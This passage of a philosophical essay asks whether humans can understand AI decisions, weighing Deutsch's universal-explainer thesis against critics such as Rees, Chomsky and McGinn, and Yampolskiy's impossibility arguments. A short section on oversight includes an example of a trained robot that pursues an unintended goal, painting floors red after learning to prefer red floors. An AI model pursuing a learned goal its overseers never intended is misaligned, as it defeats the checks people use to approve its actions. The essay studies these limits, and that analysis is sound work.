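Patel thinks the thesis fails even for human beings. In his January 2022 essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, he argues that the thesis cannot explain why some animals are smart and some people are not. When he interviewed Deutsch, he said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score in the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, and that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

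Deutsch said yes. He accepts that severe brain damage can stop someone from learning things, but he told Patel that if the problem affects 24 per cent of the population, "then it's definitely not hardware". He meant that the obstacle is the ideas people already have and whether they want to learn. Some of his relatives had to migrate to a very foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Learning quantum computing might take much more than learning a language. Someone from a culture where people think in terms of pride, manliness and fear would first have to learn to think in terms of logic. Deutsch thinks adults who can't read a driving licence are in a similar position.

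The survey partly supports him. Its first report, *Adult Literacy in America* (1993), found that about a quarter of the adults at the lowest level were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English, and that more than 60 per cent had not finished high school. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a person could not have learned to read a licence.

His inference from the 24 per cent is much weaker, though, because a limitation can be common and still be physical. Around two-thirds of the world's adults, for example, have trouble digesting milk, largely for genetic reasons, and no change of culture would give them the missing enzyme.

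Patel also brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one gets by testing the same person on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that adoptive parents might be responding to some trait the twins share that researchers have never thought to control for. Patel found it simpler to suppose that the twins' brains were alike.

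Deutsch's reply does badly by his own standard. An unidentified trait that affects how parents behave without their knowing it could account for almost any result, so the explanation is easy to vary. He did say that the hardware theory also lacks an explanation, and that neither side knows how genes or upbringing would produce the difference. That seems right, but it leaves the question open, which is not enough to support his thesis.

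He could have given a better answer by using his argument about fire-making. Nearly all the adults in the survey had learned to speak a language as children. If learning a language requires guessing what other people mean and correcting the guesses, they had already done the kind of thinking that he says makes someone a universal explainer.

Claims 3 and 4 require only that some people could understand a machine's decision, so they could be true even if a quarter of the population were unable to follow quantum computing. But Patel's objection threatens them indirectly. If people differ in what they can ever understand because their brains differ, then understanding comes in degrees, and a machine could be as far above the best physicist as the physicist is above someone else. Deutsch needs a threshold that all healthy people have crossed, with no further threshold above it.

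Some of his own followers have doubts about how much the threshold implies. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, believes that if all people are universal explainers then they have "equal intellectual capacity". Bruce Nielson, a Popperian who studied machine learning at Georgia Tech, examines this step in *Computational and Explanatory Universality (IQ part 2)*, an episode of his podcast, The Theory of Anything. He sets out the most charitable case for Hall's theory and criticises Patel's alternative, that intelligence comes from hardware and scale. In another episode, he raises the possibility that people are only "approximately" universal explainers.

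Equal capacity doesn't follow from universality. Two computers can both be universal even if one is a million times faster. Two people might both be able to learn any theory, but if a particular theory would take one of them a month and the other two hundred years, only the first will ever learn it. So Hall's claim could be false even if the universal explainer thesis is true. Calling people "approximately universal" would concede more, because some explanations could then be out of everyone's reach however long they had.

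### Whether the argument covers today's AI

Deutsch distinguishes AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. He regards an AGI as a person. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes him as also saying that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

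In 2019 he used chess to explain the difference. He wrote that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could learn chess, but it might decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting moves instead of the winning ones, or refuse to play. All computer programs so far, he wrote, "have no idea what they are doing or why".

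Deutsch has since said what would change his mind. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking in Berlin and had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that the host brought Deutsch into the conversation live from Oxford. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had "figured out quantum gravity and could tell you its story", including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed to this as a test.

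The story seems to matter to Deutsch at least as much as the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and comparing this with science, which starts when someone sees a problem. This partly answers sweetlyrational, who complains that Deutsch could dismiss any machine's explanations as mimicry because he has never named a test.

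AI systems now prove major theorems, but that alone would not meet Deutsch's condition. If a mathematician picks the problem and the system finds the proof, the system has not chosen what to work on. If Deutsch is right that such systems are not universal explainers, the argument from Popper's theory doesn't apply to their decisions, since it works only for agents whose decisions rest on explanations. The argument would then offer reassurance mainly about machines that don't exist yet.

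Other people can learn the system's proof and criticise it, but, like Zagier's proof, it may contain no hint of why anyone would try that approach.

Deutsch could also be wrong about present systems. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) agrees with him, arguing that only good explanations have reach, meaning that they apply far beyond the cases they started from, and that deep learning can't achieve reach. New proofs of old conjectures are hard to reconcile with that claim. They might fit Popper's theory better than Deutsch's. If Popper was right, nothing learns by induction, although *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as "automated induction". A program that proposes steps in a proof and discards those that a checker rejects is much closer to Popper's trial and the elimination of error.

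Language is also a problem for Deutsch's argument. In 2019 he argued that children must be creative and critical thinkers because otherwise they could not learn to speak. Large language models have since become fluent in dozens of languages. If they are doing some of what Deutsch calls thinking, his argument may cover them after all. If they are not, fluency doesn't require such thinking, and he loses part of his evidence that everyone who can speak is a universal explainer. He could say that models learn from vastly more text than any child hears, and so must be learning in some other way. But that would mean there are at least two ways to learn a language, only one of which involves explaining.

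Deutsch's thesis that people are universal explainers might still help with systems that explain nothing themselves. It implies that people could find the explanation of a network's decision, if there is one. Biologists, for example, understand a good deal about wolves, though wolves can't explain their own behavior. Dan Gish, a listener, asked Nielson whether the incomprehensibility of language models refutes the thesis, and Nielson answered in the episode *Is the Universal Explainer Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. Failures so far don't refute the thesis, because it is about what people could do with unlimited effort, and it is hard to say what would refute such a claim.

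### Explaining a decision and predicting it

People sometimes argue that a superintelligent machine would be incomprehensible because nobody could predict what it would do. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that knowledge is unpredictable. He was attacking the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He reasoned that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Predicting a discovery in full detail would mean making it now. Popper added that a machine could not avoid this limit by calculating its own future results, because it would finish the calculation only after the results had arrived.

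Deutsch makes a similar argument about programming an AGI. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an example in which someone wants a program to produce new explanations of dark matter and writes down a list of acceptable answers. If the program gives one of those answers, it hasn't produced anything new, because the person who wrote the list had already thought of it.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once submitted a story about a character of superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't give a character cleverer plans than the author can think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made the same point with chess in 2008. If you could predict every move of a stronger player, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. You can't, but you can still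 be fairly sure that the stronger player will win.

These arguments are about predicting a decision, and they don't show that it would be inexplicable afterwards. Popper's argument applies only before a discovery, while the knowledge doesn't yet exist. Newton's contemporaries could not have predicted his theory of gravity, but students now learn it at school. Vinge's and Yudkowsky's point is that a good move is hard to find among a great many bad ones, and someone who has already seen the move doesn't have to find it. Most people who do cryptic crosswords have given up on a clue and then understood it as soon as they saw the answer.

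Some solvers see the answer and still don't understand how the clue works. But the fact that an answer was unpredictable is no evidence of whether people can understand it once they see it. A coin toss is unpredictable, and there is little to understand about it. People predicted the orbits of planets for centuries before they could explain them.

For anyone who has to approve a decision, however, the time it takes to find an explanation can matter more than whether one exists. Suppose an AI that manages a power grid asks permission to disconnect a major line, and the operators have ten minutes to answer. If they would need three weeks to work out why, they must either refuse or trust the machine. Three weeks later they might discover a mistake and stop it from happening again, but they couldn't undo the blackout it had caused.

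The operators in this case at least have a particular proposal to examine. Popper's argument doesn't stop anyone from understanding a decision after the machine makes it and before it takes effect, and the operators could have done so with three weeks instead of ten minutes. Someone who licenses a machine to run the grid for a year without asking permission has a harder task, because they have to judge decisions that the machine hasn't made yet and that may depend on things nobody knows yet.

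People don't have to foresee each decision, only whether the results will be acceptable. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the suggestion that it is enough to know what a machine is aiming for. For example, nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They reply that people rarely know the aims of a trained system so well. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may in fact have learned to prefer red floors, and if given red paint it may start painting the ground.

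They also suspect that reliable prediction of this kind may be impossible. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates. If there were a simple method for predicting whether a machine would do harm, the machine could apply it to itself and learn the result in advance, so they conclude that there can be no such method. The weak point in this argument is that predicting one feature of a decision is much easier than predicting the whole decision. A person choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will choose, but they can be practically certain that they won't poison the guests. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict their choice of dinner, although the calculation would take far more work than the choice itself.

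Deutsch also doubts that an AGI can be vetted in advance. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he writes that there is no way to prove from its initial state what it will never think, "short of running it". A regulator could first run a copy in a simulated power grid, but simulating a year of operation at normal speed takes a year, and the copy would learn only from what happened in the simulation.

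## Whether a limit on human understanding needs a reason

Deutsch argues from computation, and separately from Popper, that people can understand anything. He also has a more modest argument, that people who believe in a limit have given no good reason for one.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch quotes Martin Rees's speculation that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch calls this claim "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" and writes that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

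Deutsch's reply relies on a general principle about impossibility, which *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, quotes in full. According to this principle, someone with the right knowledge could bring about any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid. If people could never bring about some change, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, so some law would have to account for this one. Understanding an idea is a physical change in a brain, so the principle should cover that too.

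Harris asked whether this was just a clever tautology, like the old proof that a perfect being must exist because existing is part of being perfect. Deutsch answered that if people could never leave the solar system, the laws of nature would have to include some undiscovered barrier, say at 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the sun. He compared asking how we know there is no such barrier to asking, as creationists do, how we know the Earth didn't begin 6,000 years ago. No evidence could distinguish the creationists' theory from one that dates the beginning to 7,000 years ago.

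Put together, the argument runs:

1. If people could never understand something, a law of nature or a consequence of one must be stopping them.
2. In that case there is an explanation of what stops them.
3. The only limits anyone has explained are limits of speed and memory, and people can extend both.
4. Saying that something may be beyond us, without explaining why, is a bad explanation, because it could be said of anything.
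5. So we should reject the claim that some truths are permanently beyond us.

The first two steps are plausible, but they allow for more limits than Deutsch wants. Harris imagined two surgeons on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. Their friend gets appendicitis, and they know how to operate but have nothing to make a scalpel from. Deutsch agreed that the surgeons might be unable to save him, and counted this as a limit that the laws of physics impose on people in that place. A brain could likewise lack the material for building certain ideas. Deutsch could answer that someone can bring metal to the island, but the equivalent for a brain is an implant, which supports claim 3 but not claim 4.

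The conclusion also concerns only what people should believe, not whether a limit exists. Nobody in ancient Athens could have explained why messages can't travel faster than light, but the limit still applied to them.

### Explicable to whom?

The comparison with the supernatural is a good warning about method. Suppose an engineer is asked why a network refused a loan and answers that the decision is beyond human understanding. The same answer would fit if the network had approved the loan, and it encourages everyone to stop looking for an explanation.

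The charge is less fair as a description of what Rees believes. He doesn't think anything breaks the laws of nature, only that some insights may have to wait for a "post-human intelligence". The philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks people will never solve certain problems, calls his position "transcendental naturalism" because he expects the answers to be ordinary scientific ones. In his Dewey Lectures, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues that if people are "biological organisms, not angels", their minds should have a limited range like any other part of the body, and that a mind without limits would be supernatural.

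Deutsch treats "some truths are beyond people" as if it meant "some truths have no explanation", but a truth could have an explanation that people cannot understand. To get from "the world is explicable" to "the world is explicable to us", he needs the universal explainer thesis, which holds that all minds capable of explaining things can understand the same explanations. He does believe this. *Book Review* quotes his prediction that artificial scientists will never use concepts "that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". But the comparison with the supernatural gives no independent support for the thesis, because anyone who doubts the thesis can reject the comparison.

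### Apes, chickens and nine-year-olds

Rees's statements are more cautious than Deutsch's reply suggests. In the New Statesman (2010), he wrote that some aspects of reality might elude us as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. In a later essay, *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* (Confluence), he calls the existence of a limit a hunch. He expects complexity to cause more trouble than remoteness. Simple equations describe a black hole exactly, and a block of salt repeats one pattern down to its atoms, but an animal has different structure at every scale. He suspects that very complex systems, such as our brains, will be the first we fail to understand. A large neural network is probably more like a brain than a black hole in this respect.

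Harris's reason for the limit is that evolution shaped human intuitions to suit things of middling size, speed and age, because those mattered to our ancestors. He regards our success with atoms and galaxies as a "happy accident" that gives us no reason to expect we can go on indefinitely. This reasoning was behind his question about the alien and the chicken. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, find a similar argument in the work of Steven Pinker, who wrote in 1997 that natural selection is economical and would not have produced brainpower that our ancestors didn't need.

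The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human understanding would have limits however it had evolved. He argued that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which determines what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". An AI would have such limits too, and might be unable to have some of the thoughts that people have.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of limits on human understanding a "truism". He divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. His example is a rat in a maze where the correct turns are at the prime-numbered junctions (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). No amount of training helps, because rats lack the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks that whatever gives a creature its abilities also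 sets its limits, just as the genes that let people grow arms prevent them from growing wings. In the Dewey Lectures, he adds that the human mind comes with a limited range of "admissible hypotheses", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The mind's structure also limits which questions people can ask, so they might never notice what they were missing.

Chomsky also replies by name to Deutsch, who says that progress is unbounded. He answers that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". There are infinitely many English sentences, but none is in Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that endless progress would let us understand everything, because people could go on discovering things forever and still never discover some particular thing.

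McGinn, who gave cognitive closure its standard definition in 1989, later proposed a mechanism for it. According to Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), McGinn thinks people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine. He argues that nobody can understand consciousness this way, as a product of parts of the brain. Fodor reviewed McGinn's work in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*) and summarized his diagnosis by saying that people may be "smart in the wrong way".

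Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument is hard to extend to an AI's decisions. A computer program consists entirely of basic elements that combine according to exact rules, which is the kind of thing he thinks people are good at understanding. A neural network is hard to understand because it has so many elements. Someone could argue that the right explanation of its decisions needs concepts that don't break down into parts, but they would have to say why.

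In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a better analogy than the chimpanzee. He considers people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They can talk and reason, but they can't understand general relativity. If they were the only people alive, general relativity would still be true, and any of them who claimed that reality includes only what their kind could understand would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason why some other beings couldn't be related to us as we are to these people.

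### Where the analogies fail

Deutsch told Harris that a chicken's neurons are probably about as fast as ours, but that it lacks memory and the right knowledge, including how to learn a language and what an explanation is. A chimpanzee doesn't learn arithmetic and Newton's laws and then fail to learn quantum theory. If Deutsch is right that animals create no explanations, we can infer little from their failure about whether a creature that creates many would ever reach a limit on what it could explain.

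This answer doesn't work against Nagel, because nine-year-olds explain things all the time. Deutsch could say that Nagel's people are universal explainers too, and that they could learn relativity with enough time and good tools. Their permanent mental age would then mean only that they are slow or lack knowledge. If he said instead that they aren't universal explainers, he would have to accept that a being can talk, reason and explain and still have a limited range. That would weaken his argument that anyone who has learned a language has shown unlimited ability. He would presumably give the first reply, but nobody has shown that it is true of every such mind.

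Harris proposed another thought experiment, in which a plague in 1850 killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and all later generations had an IQ of exactly 100. He thought that nobody would have invented computers and that such people would be unable to understand the subject at all. Deutsch rejected the premise, since he thinks IQ depends on knowledge and culture. He added that something like this nightmare did happen for almost all of human existence, when people had the capacity to do science but their cultures kept them from doing it.

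A thought experiment by Boudry and colleagues supports him. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and note that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. They conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, and physicists now use curved space-time every day. So the fact that evolution didn't prepare people for a subject is poor evidence that they can't learn it, which seriously weakens Harris's argument. The example is biased, though, because it uses a subject that people eventually mastered. If the aliens had also listed something that people really can't understand, nobody could now point to it to show that the aliens were right.

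The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized McGinn in 1991, saying that someone defending a thesis about the outer limits of the mind should at least look at the concepts that brain science has made available. In a later book, which Boudry and colleagues quote, he also argued against McGinn that stating a supposedly unanswerable question gives people "a topic of investigation". This is a problem for McGinn because he names consciousness as his example. The argument does not apply to a limit on which questions people can ask, because nobody could state the questions beyond that limit.

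### Picturing a theory and having one

Rees's separate objection to Deutsch is that computing something is not the same as comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a short rule. To test a complex number c, which corresponds to a point on a plane, you start from zero and repeatedly square the result and add c. If the results stay within bounds, c belongs to the set. A cheap computer can draw the shape, but nobody given only the rule could visualise it as they can a circle.

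Vlerick and Boudry would say that this example confuses two kinds of closure. Representational closure means that people can't produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure, which Boudry and colleagues later renamed imaginative closure, means that people can't intuitively grasp the theory even if they have it. McGinn wants to establish the first, but Vlerick and Boudry point out that his evidence is mostly about bewilderment. He writes that the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about mind and matter. Quantum mechanics also bewilders people, but it is one of the most accurate theories anyone has found.

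A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, shows the difference between picturing something and understanding it. Probably nobody can picture one, but its corners are easy to count. Sliding a square out of its plane makes a cube and doubles the corners from four to eight. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction doubles them again, to 16. The tesseract has 32 edges, which is twice the cube's 12 plus one traced by each of the cube's eight corners as it moves. Someone who can work this out understands tesseracts well, in the sense that they can answer new questions and catch mistakes. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that the Mandelbrot set is one piece, although early computer pictures seemed to show separate islands.

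If understanding means being able to use an explanation, being unable to picture what it describes matters little. Intuition can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the calculations, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before working it out. They also point out that people build metaphors on other metaphors. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which Newton had explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

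But this distinction makes it easy to miss a third possibility, that people might have an accurate theory they can neither picture nor reason with. For example, a computer model might predict a network's decisions perfectly but be too complicated for anyone to follow. Boudry and colleagues accept that a time may come when "no-one at all" can grasp some theories. They regard this as a limit on imagination that leaves scientific knowledge intact. For an AI's decisions it would be a more serious failure, since people would have an explanation that nobody understood. Claim 2 could then be true even though claim 3 was false.

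Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have refuted McGinn's argument but have not shown that the human mind can understand everything.

### Tools, colleagues and swamps

Boudry and colleagues think that most talk of limits on human understanding mistakenly considers one brain on its own. Film turns X-rays into something people can see, and computers let scientists model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community does. Dennett called this "distributed comprehension".

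The examples of tools are convincing, but the Higgs example doesn't settle whether a thousand specialists understand a decision that none of them grasps as a whole. Many physicists understand the main idea behind the Higgs boson, and they mostly divide the details among themselves.

They also expect a limit on human understanding to be more like a swamp than a wall that people suddenly run into, with each step taking more effort than the last but no particular step being impossible. That seems a better description of how research slows down. It offers limited comfort to someone who needs an explanation of a machine's decision, because the effort required can still become too great for anyone to reach one.

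### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of tools and helpers, present or future, would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, since nobody knows what tools people will invent. A fair rule would put some burden of proof on both sides.

A single example would prove that some truth is beyond human understanding. But nobody can produce a thought that no human can think, and an unsolved problem isn't a clear example, because someone may solve it next year. We would expect to have no clear examples whether or not there were limits, so the lack of examples is very weak evidence for either side.

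"Nothing is beyond human understanding" is a claim about every truth, including those nobody has thought of yet. A long list of past successes doesn't prove it, as a follower of Popper should accept. Failures don't refute it either, as long as the claim allows unlimited effort. Deutsch can still defend it as a consequence of a good theory of how minds work, but then its support comes from that theory, and he can't treat it as the default until someone proves otherwise.

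It can be reasonable to believe in a limit without being able to say where it is. Someone who has written a long reference book may be sure it contains a mistake, even after checking every page and finding none, because other long books have had mistakes. Chomsky and Fodor reason in the same way that human minds have limits because all other minds seem to have them. Deutsch objects that those other minds don't create explanations, so human beings can't be grouped with them. Much of the dispute is about whether people are one more species with its own range of understanding or the first members of a different class.

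In Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, the science journalist John Horgan objects that Deutsch contradicts himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and also to have more mysteries to solve forever. But these wishes are compatible, because scientists could solve every mystery they meet while new ones keep arising.

Chomsky thinks that experiments could help show where the limits are. People know about the rat's limit because they understand prime numbers and can watch the rat fail. Nothing has been able to watch people this way, but an advanced AI might. If it kept solving one type of problem, and years of patient teaching never helped anyone understand how, that would be some evidence of a human limit. (Researchers have already tried to teach grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero.) People's failure to learn would still be ambiguous, because the AI's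 method might have no general explanation to teach.

### Testing three proposed limits

Deutsch is right that "it may be beyond us" is too easy to say. Anyone who proposes a limit on human understanding should be able to name a feature of human brains or lives that would cause it, and should say whether the limit would remain if people had tools, more time and one another's help. Rees doesn't name such a feature, although his hunch may still be true. Three other proposals do better.

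One possible reason for a limit is working memory. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. An essay titled *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* gives the example of a child who can follow why one side can force checkmate in two moves, but not why it can force checkmate in four, because that reasoning is too long. The child may still know what "checkmate in four" means. A board and a notebook would help, and Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, argues that computers can take over long deductions that would strain human memory.

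Practice helps too, but only with some material. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but hardly better when the pieces were placed at random. People hold more in working memory by finding patterns. If a decision has no pattern to find, the limit still applies, but claim 2 is then already in doubt.

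Innate limits on which concepts people can form would be harder to overcome. Notebooks and extra years wouldn't help someone whose mind could never form the right hypothesis. Colleagues wouldn't help either if everyone were born with the same limit, just as a thousand rats do no better than one in a prime-number maze. But the evidence for such a limit is thin. Chomsky gives a general reason to expect one without saying which ideas it excludes, and people have learned curved geometry and quantum theory with brains that evolved for neither. Instruments can sometimes make up for a missing ability, as when sailors use them to match the navigation of ants and bees. If instruments failed, the only remaining option would be to change the brain, which claim 3 allows and claim 4 does not.

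Lifespan is the most obvious mechanism that could limit human understanding. Teamwork overcomes this limit more often than one might expect, because each generation writes textbooks for the next, and a student can now learn in a few months what took Newton decades to discover. This works as long as someone can keep shortening the explanation. If even the shortest version took more than a lifetime to learn, claim 4 would fail, however good the teachers were. We can't learn from the human brain whether an AI's decisions have explanations that long.

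## What the impossibility theorems show

The limits on human understanding proposed so far depend on unsettled facts about brains. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to establish a limit mathematically instead. He argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of superintelligent systems "will never be explainable, even in principle".

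Yampolskiy defines two properties. Unexplainability means that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both definitions refer only to "certain decisions", and Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

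Yampolskiy's main example is a program that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. It could report all 100 facts and its network's weights, but the applicant would learn nothing useful. It could name the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different. He concludes that an explanation can be accurate or understandable but not both.

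This argument conflates two meanings of "accurate": "true" and "complete". "You would have got the loan with half the debt" leaves out nearly everything the program did, but it can be true, and the bank can check it by running the application again with half the debt. Similarly, "641 is prime" leaves out every collision between the dominoes and gets nothing wrong. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if "accurate" means "complete", and the complete account of a decision is its trace. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) more or less accept this in *Impossibility Results in AI*, where they write that the only perfectly correct explanation is the whole computation, on the principle "I did it, because of how I did it". Hardly anyone disputes that such a trace is too long for people to take in.

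A complete explanation can still matter. Someone who must guarantee that a machine will never take a certain action needs to know about the rare cases that a short explanation leaves out.

### Counting the short descriptions

Yampolskiy argues that explaining a decision means compressing it, because a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant. He represents the model and data behind a decision as a whole number, then relies on a standard proof that no method can shorten every number without losing information.

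The proof only involves counting. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, namely four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string. So at least one three-bit string can't have a shorter description of its own.

Large savings are even rarer. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by k bits or more, someone needs a description of at most n − k bits, and the number of those is

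1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Each description can stand for only one string, so the proportion of n-bit strings that anyone can shorten by k bits or more is less than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ, which is 2¹⁻ᵏ. However long the strings are, fewer than one in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string is incompressible if that program is about as long as the string itself. Almost all strings are incompressible, but an AI's decisions are not a random sample of strings.

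Suppose a loan program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, makes a billion yes-or-no decisions, which take a billion bits to record. Anyone who has the applications can reproduce that record by running the program on them, so the program and a short instruction are enough to describe it. Together they are less than 1 per cent of the record's length, and the percentage falls as the program makes more decisions. The same is true of any agent whose decisions all follow from its program and its inputs. Yampolskiy himself says that an AI's decisions are "completely derived from the code/model" and the input data.

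An incompressible decision can have a good explanation too. If an AI picks a 1,000-bit password using random noise, the password almost certainly can't be compressed. The explanation is that the AI needed a password nobody could guess. As with Railton's decaying nucleus, there is no further reason why it picked this password rather than another. Yampolskiy warns that an AI that restricted itself to compressible decisions would make worse ones, and he is right about passwords, although they aren't hard to explain.

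### The size of the program

Even if the record of decisions is no more complex than the program, the program could still be too complex for people to understand. Reading the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model as text would take about 2,500 years without a break, at 250 words a minute and six characters to a word. If the weights are incompressible, no complete description of them is much shorter, so nobody could read one in a lifetime.

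Some networks can be compressed. Engineers often round 16-bit weights to four bits with little loss of performance, which would cut the reading time to just over 600 years but would not make the network any easier to understand.

AlphaZero, a more extreme case, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Someone with the rules, the training program and the starting value for its random numbers could in principle reproduce every weight. That description might run to a few thousand lines, but reading all of it would not show a person why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. The shortest description of a system can therefore be useless as an explanation.

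An incompressible system can also be easy to explain. Nobody could shorten a telephone directory much, and hardly anyone could memorise one. But if it gives a certain number for Mrs Jones, the explanation is that this number is printed next to her name. A network might likewise store a vast number of unrelated facts and use only a few of them in each decision.

The hard case for claim 2 would be a decision that depended on billions of weights at once, with no pattern in how they combined. We can't learn whether trained networks make such decisions by counting strings, because training favours networks that pick up regularities in their data.

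### Treating an explanation as a proof

Yampolskiy also argues that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be too long for anyone to read, and some truths have no proof.

The second point comes from the logician Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931. Charlesworth (2019) summarises them in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, giving the first in a form that another logician later strengthened. The theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check any proof. If a formal system includes basic arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction, some statement can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Nor can anyone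 prove within the system that it never leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians can prove this by adding axioms, but the enlarged system has unprovable statements of its own.

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions have no explanation. He matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and some true conjectures have no proof. He admits that this matching need not preserve what the decisions mean. That seems to defeat the argument, because someone could just as well match every decision with a provable conjecture and conclude that all decisions are explicable.

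A matching that preserves meaning pairs "The AI chose y when given x" with the arithmetical statement that its program, given x, stops with the output y. If that statement is true, the list of the program's steps proves it. The statement that a system never leads to a contradiction is different, because no finite list of steps could establish that something never happens. Gödel's theorems therefore do not affect claim 1.

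A proof that a decision was correct also justifies the decision without explaining why it was made. If a chess program blunders its queen, nobody can prove that the move was right, but a programmer may find the bug that caused it. An AI might also check the first trillion cases of a conjecture that has no proof, find no exception, and bet that the conjecture is true. Those checks would explain the bet.

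Gödel's theorems limit machines as much as people. If a truth cannot be proved in a given system, a superintelligence working in that system cannot prove it either, so any decision that relies on that truth must rest on something other than a proof in that system. The superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but people could adopt them too.

### Deciding for every program at once

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend Rice's theorem as a tool for finding limits in AI.

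No method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever refuse a loan. If such a method existed, someone could take any program M and write a new one that first runs M and then, if M stops, refuses a loan. Applying the method to the new program would reveal whether M stops, and no method can do that for every M.

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method for predicting what every program will do, but someone can still work out what a particular program will do. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly stop. The theorems also concern what a program will do, whereas someone explaining a past decision starts from a run that has already ended.

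A language model with fixed limits on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, someone could answer any question about its responses by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, so the search would take too long to carry out, but the questions are still decidable. This argument does not apply to an agent that could run indefinitely and store unlimited notes.

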